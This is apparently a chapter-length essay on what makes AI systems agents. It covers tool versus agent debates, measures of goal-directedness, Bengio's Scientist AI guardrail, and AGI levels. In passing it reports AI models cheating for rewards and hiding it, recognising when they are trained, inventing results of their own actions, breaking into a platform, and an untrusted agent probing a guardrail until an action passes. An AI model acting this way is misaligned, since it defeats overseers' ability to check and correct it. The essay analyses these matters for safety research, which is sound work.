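Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it. MEG compares the goal only with chance and ignores the mechanism, so a thermostat that always switches correctly gets the maximum score, like the perfect mouse. For the adaptation test, suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

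The tests also give different results for game-playing programs. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider "it wants to win" a far simpler description of this network than a long list of numerical weights. But under the adaptation test, such a network generally stops being an agent when its training ends, because it can't adjust to new rules. A chess program that looks ahead using a rulebook could adjust if someone changed the rulebook. Under this test, two programs could therefore play exactly the same moves and only one would be an agent.

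The route planner is a problem for Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. All three tests count any output as an action, including a route shown on a screen, so a tool that only gives advice can still qualify as an agent.

The adaptation test does separate two kinds of route planner, though. Either kind will display a different route if it learns that a road has closed. If drivers started doing the opposite of what it displayed, an ordinary planner would keep giving the same advice, because it scores routes and not drivers' reactions to them. A planner whose developers kept retraining it on how quickly people arrived would change its advice. It would be adapting to its influence on people, which is what worried Yudkowsky about planning oracles.

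Kenton and colleagues find a similar problem in a proposed design for an online content recommender. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it has no incentive to change users' opinions. But developers usually build such models from records of past users' behavior. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the records would change, which would change the model and therefore the recommendations. By this test, the system influences people in a goal-directed way even though it only displays content.

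A chatbot is harder still to classify. Its weights don't change during a conversation, which suggests it isn't an agent. But if a user tells it that a command now has a different effect, it may pick another command. Kenton and colleagues class humans as agents partly because humans are easy to inform in this way. MEG doesn't help if the observer looks only at the chatbot's text, because any system that always gives the same output gets the maximum score for "wanting" to give that output. Measuring something outside the chat, such as whether the user buys a product, would make more sense. But the observer would then need to see how other chatbots affect the same kind of user, which would be expensive.

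### Where the system ends

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows what the system is, which is a large assumption for modern AI products. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) describes an agent as a model inside a "harness", the software that manages its memory and connects it to tools.

Suppose an office assistant archives files with a command that, after an update, deletes them instead. The model on its own keeps no record of this and will make the same mistake tomorrow. If the harness saves a note about the lost files and shows it to the model next time, the assistant will use another command. The assistant then passes the adaptation test that the model alone fails, even though the weights are identical. According to Schneider, today's agents mostly learn this way, by rewriting their stored instructions and skills while their weights stay the same.

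The number of agents an analyst finds also depends on how detailed the model is. Some learning systems consist of a "critic", which estimates how good each action would be, and an "actor", which follows the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues find two agents if they model the parts separately and one if they model the system as a whole. Both models are accurate, but an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its surroundings.

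It can also be hard to separate a machine from its user. When a human and a robot have exactly the same goal, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to a single agent. *Discovering Agents* describes this as an error that it hopes can be fixed. Until then, the procedure might treat a driver and a route planner as one agent, and it could not be used to tell which of them is the tool.

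It makes sense to classify a product by looking at the whole system people will use. If an assistant adds memory, a browser and a company's passwords to a model, we learn little about the assistant by classifying the model alone.

### Experiments on language models

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

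goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of the blocks were noisy, so it needed to repeat them. The researchers first gave each model the measuring job alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks it would have chosen with errors of that size. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its measuring allows.

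"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, each with three to five blocks. No model was clearly using its full abilities on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

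The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something stable. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions. Reasoning models are now standard, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. A low score also doesn't make a model a tool, because a model that skips steps still chooses actions and carries them out.

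The later paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in text mazes and also examined its internal representations. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction. When it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys are usually useful in games.

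The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were blurry, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map, and that someone who tested only its behaviour would mistake those errors for the lack of a goal.

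Some of that 58% is probably luck, since a wrong move can fit a blurry map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one. And the researchers could change the model's moves only by altering the internal activity in every layer of the network at once, not in a single layer. Arghal and colleagues therefore haven't shown that the model uses the map they found to choose its moves.

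### Scales and cut-offs

Since the tests disagree at the borderline, some authors describe degrees of agency instead. Schneider adapts a scale of autonomy with five levels:

- **0:** classical machine learning, which does the narrow task it was trained for
- **1:** generative AI, which handles simple tasks on direct instruction
- **2:** an agent that manages tasks with several steps while people oversee it and intervene
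- **3:** an agent that completes complex tasks with occasional guidance
- **4:** an agent that decides and acts independently

The same survey also has a yes-or-no table that marks generative AI as not autonomous and agentic AI as autonomous. Levels 2, 3 and 4 all count as autonomous, so the table doesn't show whether a person is overseeing the work, which is the difference that matters most for control.

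A single scale of agency also hides differences that affect which precautions a system needs. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose a profile with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Knight Capital's router would score high on autonomy and efficacy and very low on the other two. A chatbot that helps to plan a research project would be nearly the reverse. Neither is simply more of an agent than the other. Knight needed to limit the router's orders, while the chatbot's user needs a way to check its advice.

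Even a precise measure doesn't have a natural cut-off. MEG adds up over decisions, so a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19 for one decision and 1.9 for ten similar ones. A perfect mouse that makes only one decision scores 0.69. With a cut-off of 1, the mouse that makes ten decisions would count as an agent, but the perfect mouse would not. Dividing by the maximum possible score would fix this problem, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

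Some decisions need a line between tools and agents, because a regulator either allows a product or doesn't. The line is easier to defend if it depends on something an inspector can check, such as whether the product can send a payment or change a prescription without a person's approval. This test is close to Karnofsky's original distinction, applied to the whole product, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the software has goals. However, it would classify the content recommender as a tool, since the recommender can only display a list.

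## Whether highly capable AI can remain a tool

YouTube's recommender is another program that can only display a list. It used to choose videos by predicting what each user would watch next. Then its developers switched to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for the results and adjusts. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports that the lead researcher called the switch YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The new system learned from the later effects of its recommendations on people, which the older one had not taken into account.

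Gwern expects similar pressure on nearly every tool AI in Karnofsky's sense, meaning one that advises and leaves people to act. He argues that agents are more useful because no person slows them down, and that they become more intelligent because a system learns more when it chooses its own data, experiments and computations. If both claims are right, anyone who keeps a capable AI as an adviser gives up speed and quality, and will probably lose to a competitor who doesn't.

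### The cost of waiting for a person

The first claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a program needs ten minutes to draft a treatment plan and a doctor needs ten minutes to check it. Making the program instantaneous would only halve the total time. But as the program gets faster, removing the doctor speeds up the process by a larger factor, even though the doctor works as well as before. Removing the doctor makes the process twice as fast at first, and about 600 times as fast once the program needs only one second.

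Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. Gwern therefore finds the Knight Capital losses unsurprising, since no firm in that business could have many people checking orders and stay profitable.

The person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs suggested moves and the players picked between them. From around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. At that stage, requiring a human to approve every move makes the play worse.

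Chess suits the argument unusually well, though. Its rules are fixed and every game has an undisputed result, so players could tell when their judgement had stopped helping. A hospital that dropped its reviewers might take years to notice that its discharge policy was hurting patients. Delay also matters far less for some decisions than for others. Waiting ten minutes can be a serious problem for a trading firm, but not for a committee deciding where to build a hospital. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that good human oversight adds value to a design process.

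The trading example is also weaker than it looks as an argument about safety, because it compares full autonomy only with a person approving every order. An automatic limit that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have prevented most of Knight's loss while barely slowing trading. A router with such a limit would still be an agent, so Gwern would be right that the advice-only version loses, but people would have much more control over that router than Knight had over its own.

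Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. That seems right. A law that requires a doctor to approve prescriptions can hold as long as every hospital has to obey it, but armies have no common regulator. Gwern notes that by 2019 the Pentagon had started to back away, in its papers, from earlier assurances that the United States would never use fully autonomous drones.

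### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

A toy problem illustrates the second claim, which is less obvious. A program has to learn the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each example consists of a dose and whether it was toxic. If the doses are random, the program needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. If it can choose the doses, it tests 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings narrow the range by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

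Real problems are rarely this simple, but Gwern reports that choosing well what to measure can still bring gains of 50% or more over spreading the measurements evenly. Gwern then extends the idea from data to everything else a system might choose. The last column of this table is an addition to Gwern's scheme.

| What the system chooses | Example | Direct effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
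| Which parts of the input to work on | Attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant words in a sentence | None |
| How long to compute | Taking more steps on a hard question | None |
| Which examples to learn from | Looking for cat photos after seeing 99 dogs and 1 cat | None, if the photos already exist |
| Its own design | Searching for a better network structure | None |
| What to try in the world | Testing arm movements until a robot can grip an object | Yes |

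The AI takes over actions from people only in the last row. Modern chatbots, for example, use attention in every reply, but a person can still decide what to do with the reply. Gwern counts all five rows as agency because similar methods work in each of them, and he sees no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Grouping them this way may be good engineering, but it weakens the case against Karnofsky, because his tool could make the first four kinds of choice and still end by displaying its results.

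Acting helps most in the last row. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, explored positions that the records didn't contain, and became superhuman. Programs that learn only from human games can also fail against very bad strategies, because good players never use them and the records don't show how to respond. Similarly, a record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grips for it to learn from.

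During training, AlphaGo acted only within a game that its programmers could simulate exactly. Once trained, it could have displayed its moves for a person to play or ignore. A developer can therefore train a system through action and still deploy it as an adviser. This is much harder for a disease or an economy, because nobody has an exact simulator of either. The system would have to experiment in the real world, or wait for people to do so.

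Two research systems from 2026 fall between these cases. The research institute Ai2 (2026) describes AutoDiscovery, which generated and tested its own hypotheses on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied set of cancer data. AutoDiscovery chose its own analyses, but the data already existed, and researchers confirmed an unexpected signal it had found. "Albert", from ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), makes more of the choices. One part explores with laboratory tools, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses what to test next. The cycle continues until the system judges that it has discovered all the laws.

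Language models have also improved by learning through action. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, developers give models problems with checkable answers and reward the series of actions that leads to a solution. The best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December. Many other things changed that year, so this kind of training shouldn't be credited with the whole rise, but the change is in the direction Gwern predicted.

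Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes it can do better. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also describes the best possible agent rather than one a developer can train in practice, and Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power. The proof measures "good" by whatever score the developer chose. An agent's extra options include harmful ones, which tool AI was meant to avoid.

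### How a chatbot becomes an agent

It takes only a short program to turn a model that answers questions into an agent:

1. Send the model the goal, a list of commands it may use and a record of what has happened so far, and ask for the next action.
2. Carry out the action.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Repeat until the model answers that it has finished, or until it reaches a limit on time or money.

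Suppose a clinic asks for a new date for a cancelled appointment. The model outputs an instruction to search the calendar, and the program runs the search and finds slots on Monday and Wednesday. The model then outputs "book Monday". The booking system rejects this because the doctor is on leave, and the program adds the rejection to the record. The model then outputs "book Wednesday", which works. The model has produced only text, which a receptionist could have read on a screen and used to enter the bookings by hand.

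This resembles the change from "report A" to "execute A" in Karnofsky's sketch, but that program worked out its answer once, from a fixed set of data. In the loop, the model receives the result that Monday failed and tries something else. A model that would be mediocre at planning a whole project in advance may therefore still complete it one step at a time.

Writing the loop that turns a model into an agent is easier than making the agent reliable. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%, so a small improvement in the model makes a large difference to what the agent can finish. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can often notice and repair their errors, but it helps explain why people could build agents out of early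 chatbots in an afternoon and then found them unreliable.

Since the same model can sit behind a chat window or inside a loop, "tool" in the advice-only sense often describes a deployment, not a model. It can even describe part of a deployment. *ElephantBroker* (2026) presents software that sorts an agent's actions into ten domains, such as payments, communication and changes to records, and gives each domain one of four settings:

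- the agent acts freely
- the agent acts, and the software logs the action for later review
- the agent waits for a person's approval
- the software blocks the action

A clinic could let its AI assistant read the calendar freely and send messages, with each message logged, but require approval for payments and forbid changes to patients' records. The assistant would be an agent when sending messages but only an adviser on payments. An automatic safety check can make these settings stricter for a particular action, but never looser.

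The model still matters because rewarding it for successful series of actions makes it better at running in a loop, even if developers sell it as a chatbot. Training on text alone can have some of the same effect. Gwern considered Bostrom's worry that a powerful tool might start to behave like an agent "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, an early language model, turned out to imitate agents very well after learning only to predict text. So an inspector should check a product's settings to see what it is allowed to do, and the model to see what it could do if somebody changed those settings. Checking the model matters more if anyone can download it, because the developer no longer chooses the settings.

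### The 2012 forecasts and what happened

Karnofsky's forecast that general AI would arrive as a tool by default looked right for a while. ChatGPT and similar models could write essays, explain medical results and produce computer code, but they mostly answered a question and then stopped. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong thread from about 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, one reader credited him with more or less foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

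The chat models also surprised people who expected a general AI to follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results. A commenter in the same thread recalled a 2017 account of how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. ChatGPT usually understands such requests. Another commenter replied, in effect, that this wouldn't help if somebody trained a desperate planner with one simple goal. That's fair, but it concerns a system somebody might choose to build and doesn't show that every general AI will be like that.

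Karnofsky was right that a very general system could be useful without acting, but he pictured a program that scores a list of options and shows its working. A chatbot produces its answer from billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, so its users get the advice without the transparency that was supposed to make it safe. He was also wrong that tools would be the default, or at least about how long that would last. He expected tools because programmers can separate the calculation from the action, but many of them recombined the two once the calculation was good enough.

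Gwern's commercial argument has held up better than the argument about intelligence. The essay describes a tool as stuck with its best guess from a static set of data, unable to improve itself. Language models then acquired a wide range of abilities from a largely static set of text, and training with rewards for actions later improved them further. This fits Gwern's remark that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but it also means that the first big step towards general AI didn't need an agent.

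People still direct much of the difficult work. In two case studies from July 2026, agents did all the engineering needed to investigate unpublished questions in AI research, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both sets of results. Other developers train models only to write research plans, which scientists refine before anyone runs an experiment. Two case studies can't show how much supervision agents need in general, but they suggest that people can delegate the steps of a project well before they can rely on agents to judge whether it has succeeded.

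### Drexler's services

One response to the appeal of agents is to get general ability from many systems that each do a limited job. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything that performs a task for someone, such as translating a document, designing a part or writing a program. As developers automate more tasks, the services cover more of what people want done, until together they can do as much as a superintelligence. No single system has to do everything or pursue a goal of its own across the whole world.

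In a hospital, one AI service might read scans, another suggest treatments, another check doses and another draw up the rota. To predict readmissions, the hospital would use a development service to build and test a new product for that task, rather than have an existing service learn it. Drexler argues that AI improvement can speed up in this way without any agent rewriting itself, because services can also perform the tasks that make up AI research. People would guide and monitor the research from outside its fastest loop, so their oversight wouldn't have to delay every step.

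This also answers Gwern's second claim. Drexler argues that learning is separate from doing a job, and that a developer can use reinforcement learning to build a product that does only one thing. In his example of self-driving cars, the developer can pool the experience of the whole fleet, train a better driver centrally and send it back to the cars, so each car doesn't have to learn to drive on its own. The cars still act, though, so many of Drexler's services would be tools in Tegmark's sense, as systems that people control, but not in Karnofsky's.

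To avoid manipulative advice, Drexler would have a service score the results of each option, as Karnofsky's sketch does, rather than the client's reaction to the advice. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, since a client may prefer the adviser who sounds best.

Bostrom had objected to a similar idea in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes. He argued that the economy contains an enormous variety of tasks, which change while people are still writing software for them. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage, but it would need to reason and plan across many domains, which is general intelligence. Drexler would reply that the development service can build whatever is missing. But a service that can build a good product for any task needs knowledge of a vast range of tasks. That service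 would therefore be general, and people would need to watch it more closely than the services it builds.

Companies haven't followed the plan very closely either. By 2026, a single language model could translate, write code and discuss a scan, whereas Drexler's plan suggests a separate product for each. Companies do divide their systems into parts, but this doesn't necessarily stop a system from being an agent. Albert's explorer, theorist and director each have a limited job, but together they choose experiments, run them and learn from the results. Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent with a single goal, but he says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

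It's hard to say what would count as a test of Comprehensive AI Services. It is partly a description of how the industry might develop, so nobody can build it in a laboratory and measure whether it's safe. Eric Drexler, who proposed it, doesn't claim that it would be safe in every respect. The services could help someone build a dangerous agent, or give more power to people who already mean harm.

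### Scientist AI and the disinterested Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach, proposing a single system that understands as much as possible but has no goals. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance that a drug will work, while its rival has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 10% chance. The system weights each prediction by the probability of its theory, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, or 66%. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 90%, which is overconfident.

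They propose three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping people build more intelligent systems safely. They also reply to the argument that a system has to act to learn. A program that can estimate its own uncertainty can work out which experiment would reduce that uncertainty most, so it can design experiments without being trained as an agent. People would get much of the benefit described in the toxic-dose example, though somebody would still have to approve and run each test.

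Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a more formal version. It centres on the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor might return 0.05 (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*).

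Two features are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is how developers prepare its data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, which includes flattery, threats and lies. For the Predictor, developers would record measurements and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a fact about who said what. "Red is the best colour" becomes "someone said that red is the best colour". The Predictor then has to explain why the person said it, rather than imitate the speaker. For ordinary claims, one possible explanation is that the claim is true.

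The second feature is that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. The Predictor would train on a fixed dataset, and its developers couldn't choose between versions based on how well they did after release. They could add observed effects of its predictions to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

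A separate layer of code decides what to release. Before it shows an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely some harm would be if it released the answer and if it didn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

increase in risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If answering would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the code returns "noprediction". In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a probability of 0.55 to the steps working and 0.30 to harm if this is revealed. Suppose the probability of harm without an answer is 0.01. Answering would then raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of about 3.75, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

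The same check could apply to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch was installed. It would be one of several safeguards, including independent verification and operational controls.

### The safety argument and its weak points

Bengio and colleagues also try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group possible Predictors by how well they fit the training target, and prove that

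chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. To argue that R is small, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small because the illustration does. A Predictor that failed to recognise slow manipulation, for example,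 could get all 10,000 judgements wrong for the same reason. They reply that nothing in training pushes towards such a pattern. That makes it less likely, but networks generalise across cases and may generalise their mistakes too.

Researchers can't calculate R or C directly. They could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

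Another objection that Bengio and colleagues answer concerns predictions that make themselves true, like the report that drove Yudkowsky's imaginary patient to suicide. If "you will die soon" and "you will recover" would each come true once the patient had read it, accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. The release code would select one using rules that people can read and audit, and those rules could favor the less harmful prediction. This is a good but partial answer, because the system as a whole would no longer be indifferent to outcomes, though people could inspect the preference built into it.

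A harder objection is that a model may have learned things that it doesn't report. In their design, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them before reaching its answer. A false explanation should therefore make the answer somewhat less accurate. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, since a network could have learned things that it can't express in words.

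The objections are strongest when the Predictor guards an agent. The designers have to specify which harms to prevent, and they acknowledge that a specification able to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They say theirs can be imperfect because nothing trains the Predictor to exploit it. But an untrusted agent may keep proposing actions until one passes the check, and so find a harm that the specification left out. The formal argument does not cover adversarial questions or agents built around the Predictor.

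Any such check also has a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program and nothing else. Such a guardrail would have to decide correctly whether any given program is dangerous, which no program can do. A finite blacklist fails too, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. But a guardrail can still block everything dangerous if it also blocks some harmless things, and Scientist AI is supposed to err in that direction. The proof doesn't establish how many harmless actions it would block, which is what matters in practice. If needless refusals often held up an agent, it would face the same commercial pressure as one that waits for a doctor.

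### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, Scientist AI was still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what data preparation must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it and leave experimental tests to future work. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

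In the experiments that LawZero lists among its research, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a Predictor would be accurate or free of goals.

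Scale is a serious problem for the plan. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero started with about $30 million, far too little to match the largest companies, so he wanted to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. If Gwern is right that agents learn faster, the guardrail would also have to keep up while learning more slowly.

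In a later interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said he expected serious trouble sooner because AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawZero now aims first to show that developers can train AI without methods that almost systematically teach it to cheat for rewards and hide the cheating.

Bengio, too, expects some people to go beyond using AI for advice. In *Introducing LawZero*, he writes that he wants to explore how the same foundation could support safe agents. Turning the Predictor into an agent would be a small step. A program could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, discard the actions that carry too much risk, carry out the best of the rest and repeat. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, provided the goal and the rules for choosing are in code that people can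 inspect. The Predictor would then be a tool inside an agent, and the people running the agent would have to control the loop as well as trust the predictions.

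## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Drexler's services could together do as much as a superintelligence, but whether they would count as an AGI depends on the definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised one of the simplest definitions among computer scientists. They use AGI to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

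Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that this leaves open which tasks and which people. An AGI might read X-rays better than a typical adult but worse than any radiologist. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who require an AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Many writers would call that superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, by contrast, argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGIs because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that range isn't enough if a system often gets things wrong.

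In its charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Work is easier to measure than cognition in general, but some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Morris and colleagues also object that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value. An AI that could do most jobs might therefore not count as AGI if the law barred it from doing them.

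The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition matters more to whether an AGI can be a tool. An advice-only hospital system that outperformed every doctor could be an AGI under Legg's definition but not under OpenAI's.

### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer to grade systems instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. They class each system as narrow or general and then assign it a performance level.

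| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| **1: Emerging** | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| **2: Competent** | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | IBM's Watson |
| **3: Expert** | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| **4: Exceptional** | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| **5: Superhuman** | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

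"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English for English writing. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 reached the Competent level at short essays and simple programs but only the Emerging level at mathematics and most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI. They hadn't placed any general system higher when they revised the paper in September 2025.

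"Levels of AGI" places older definitions of AGI on its grid of performance and generality. Legg's roughly matches Competent AGI, OpenAI's is closer to Exceptional AGI, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's is Emerging AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a system can do but use "AGI" for different levels of performance.

The grid is less precise than its percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify what share of them counts as "most". They say only that it will probably be very high and below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for dividing generality into only two categories. A system that could do everything in a hospital but nothing in a law firm would be hard to place in either category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment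 and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate problem that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or their benchmarks, and that those choices remain tied to a laboratory trying to build AGI. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), accepts that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

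### How an AGI can be used as a tool

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people use a system. The hospital examples here are illustrations.

| Level of use | Who does what | The hospital AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **0: No AI** | A person does everything | Takes no part |
| **1: Tool** | A person fully controls the task and the AI does minor parts | Corrects the spelling in a doctor's letter |
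| **2: Consultant** | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarises a patient's records |
| **3: Collaborator** | A person and the AI work as equals | Works out a diagnosis with a doctor |
| **4: Expert** | The AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the task | Plans a treatment, which a doctor comments on |
| **5: Agent** | The AI is fully autonomous | Runs the ward |

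Greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy, but people don't have to use them. A hospital could own an Exceptional AGI and use it only to check spelling. In this scheme, an AGI can therefore be a tool for one task even if it is an agent for others.

This third meaning of "tool" overlaps with the other two. An advice-only tool AI could be at level 1 or 2, since a program that summarises documents on request does substantial work but leaves any action to people. A controllable tool AI, in Tegmark's sense, could be at any level, including 5, as long as people could still direct and stop it.

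*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar separation and treats autonomy as a design decision. It outlines how an agent using the same underlying model could handle one request, for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI, at five levels of autonomy. The levels differ in how much the user has to do.

Both scales assume that people choose the level and that the system stays there. Gwern's argument about competition is a reason to doubt that people will keep choosing low levels. Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous AI behaves as people want and knows when to consult them. Their scale has no level for an AGI that goes beyond its assigned job, for example by running the ward when it was only asked to check spelling.

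### A score out of 100

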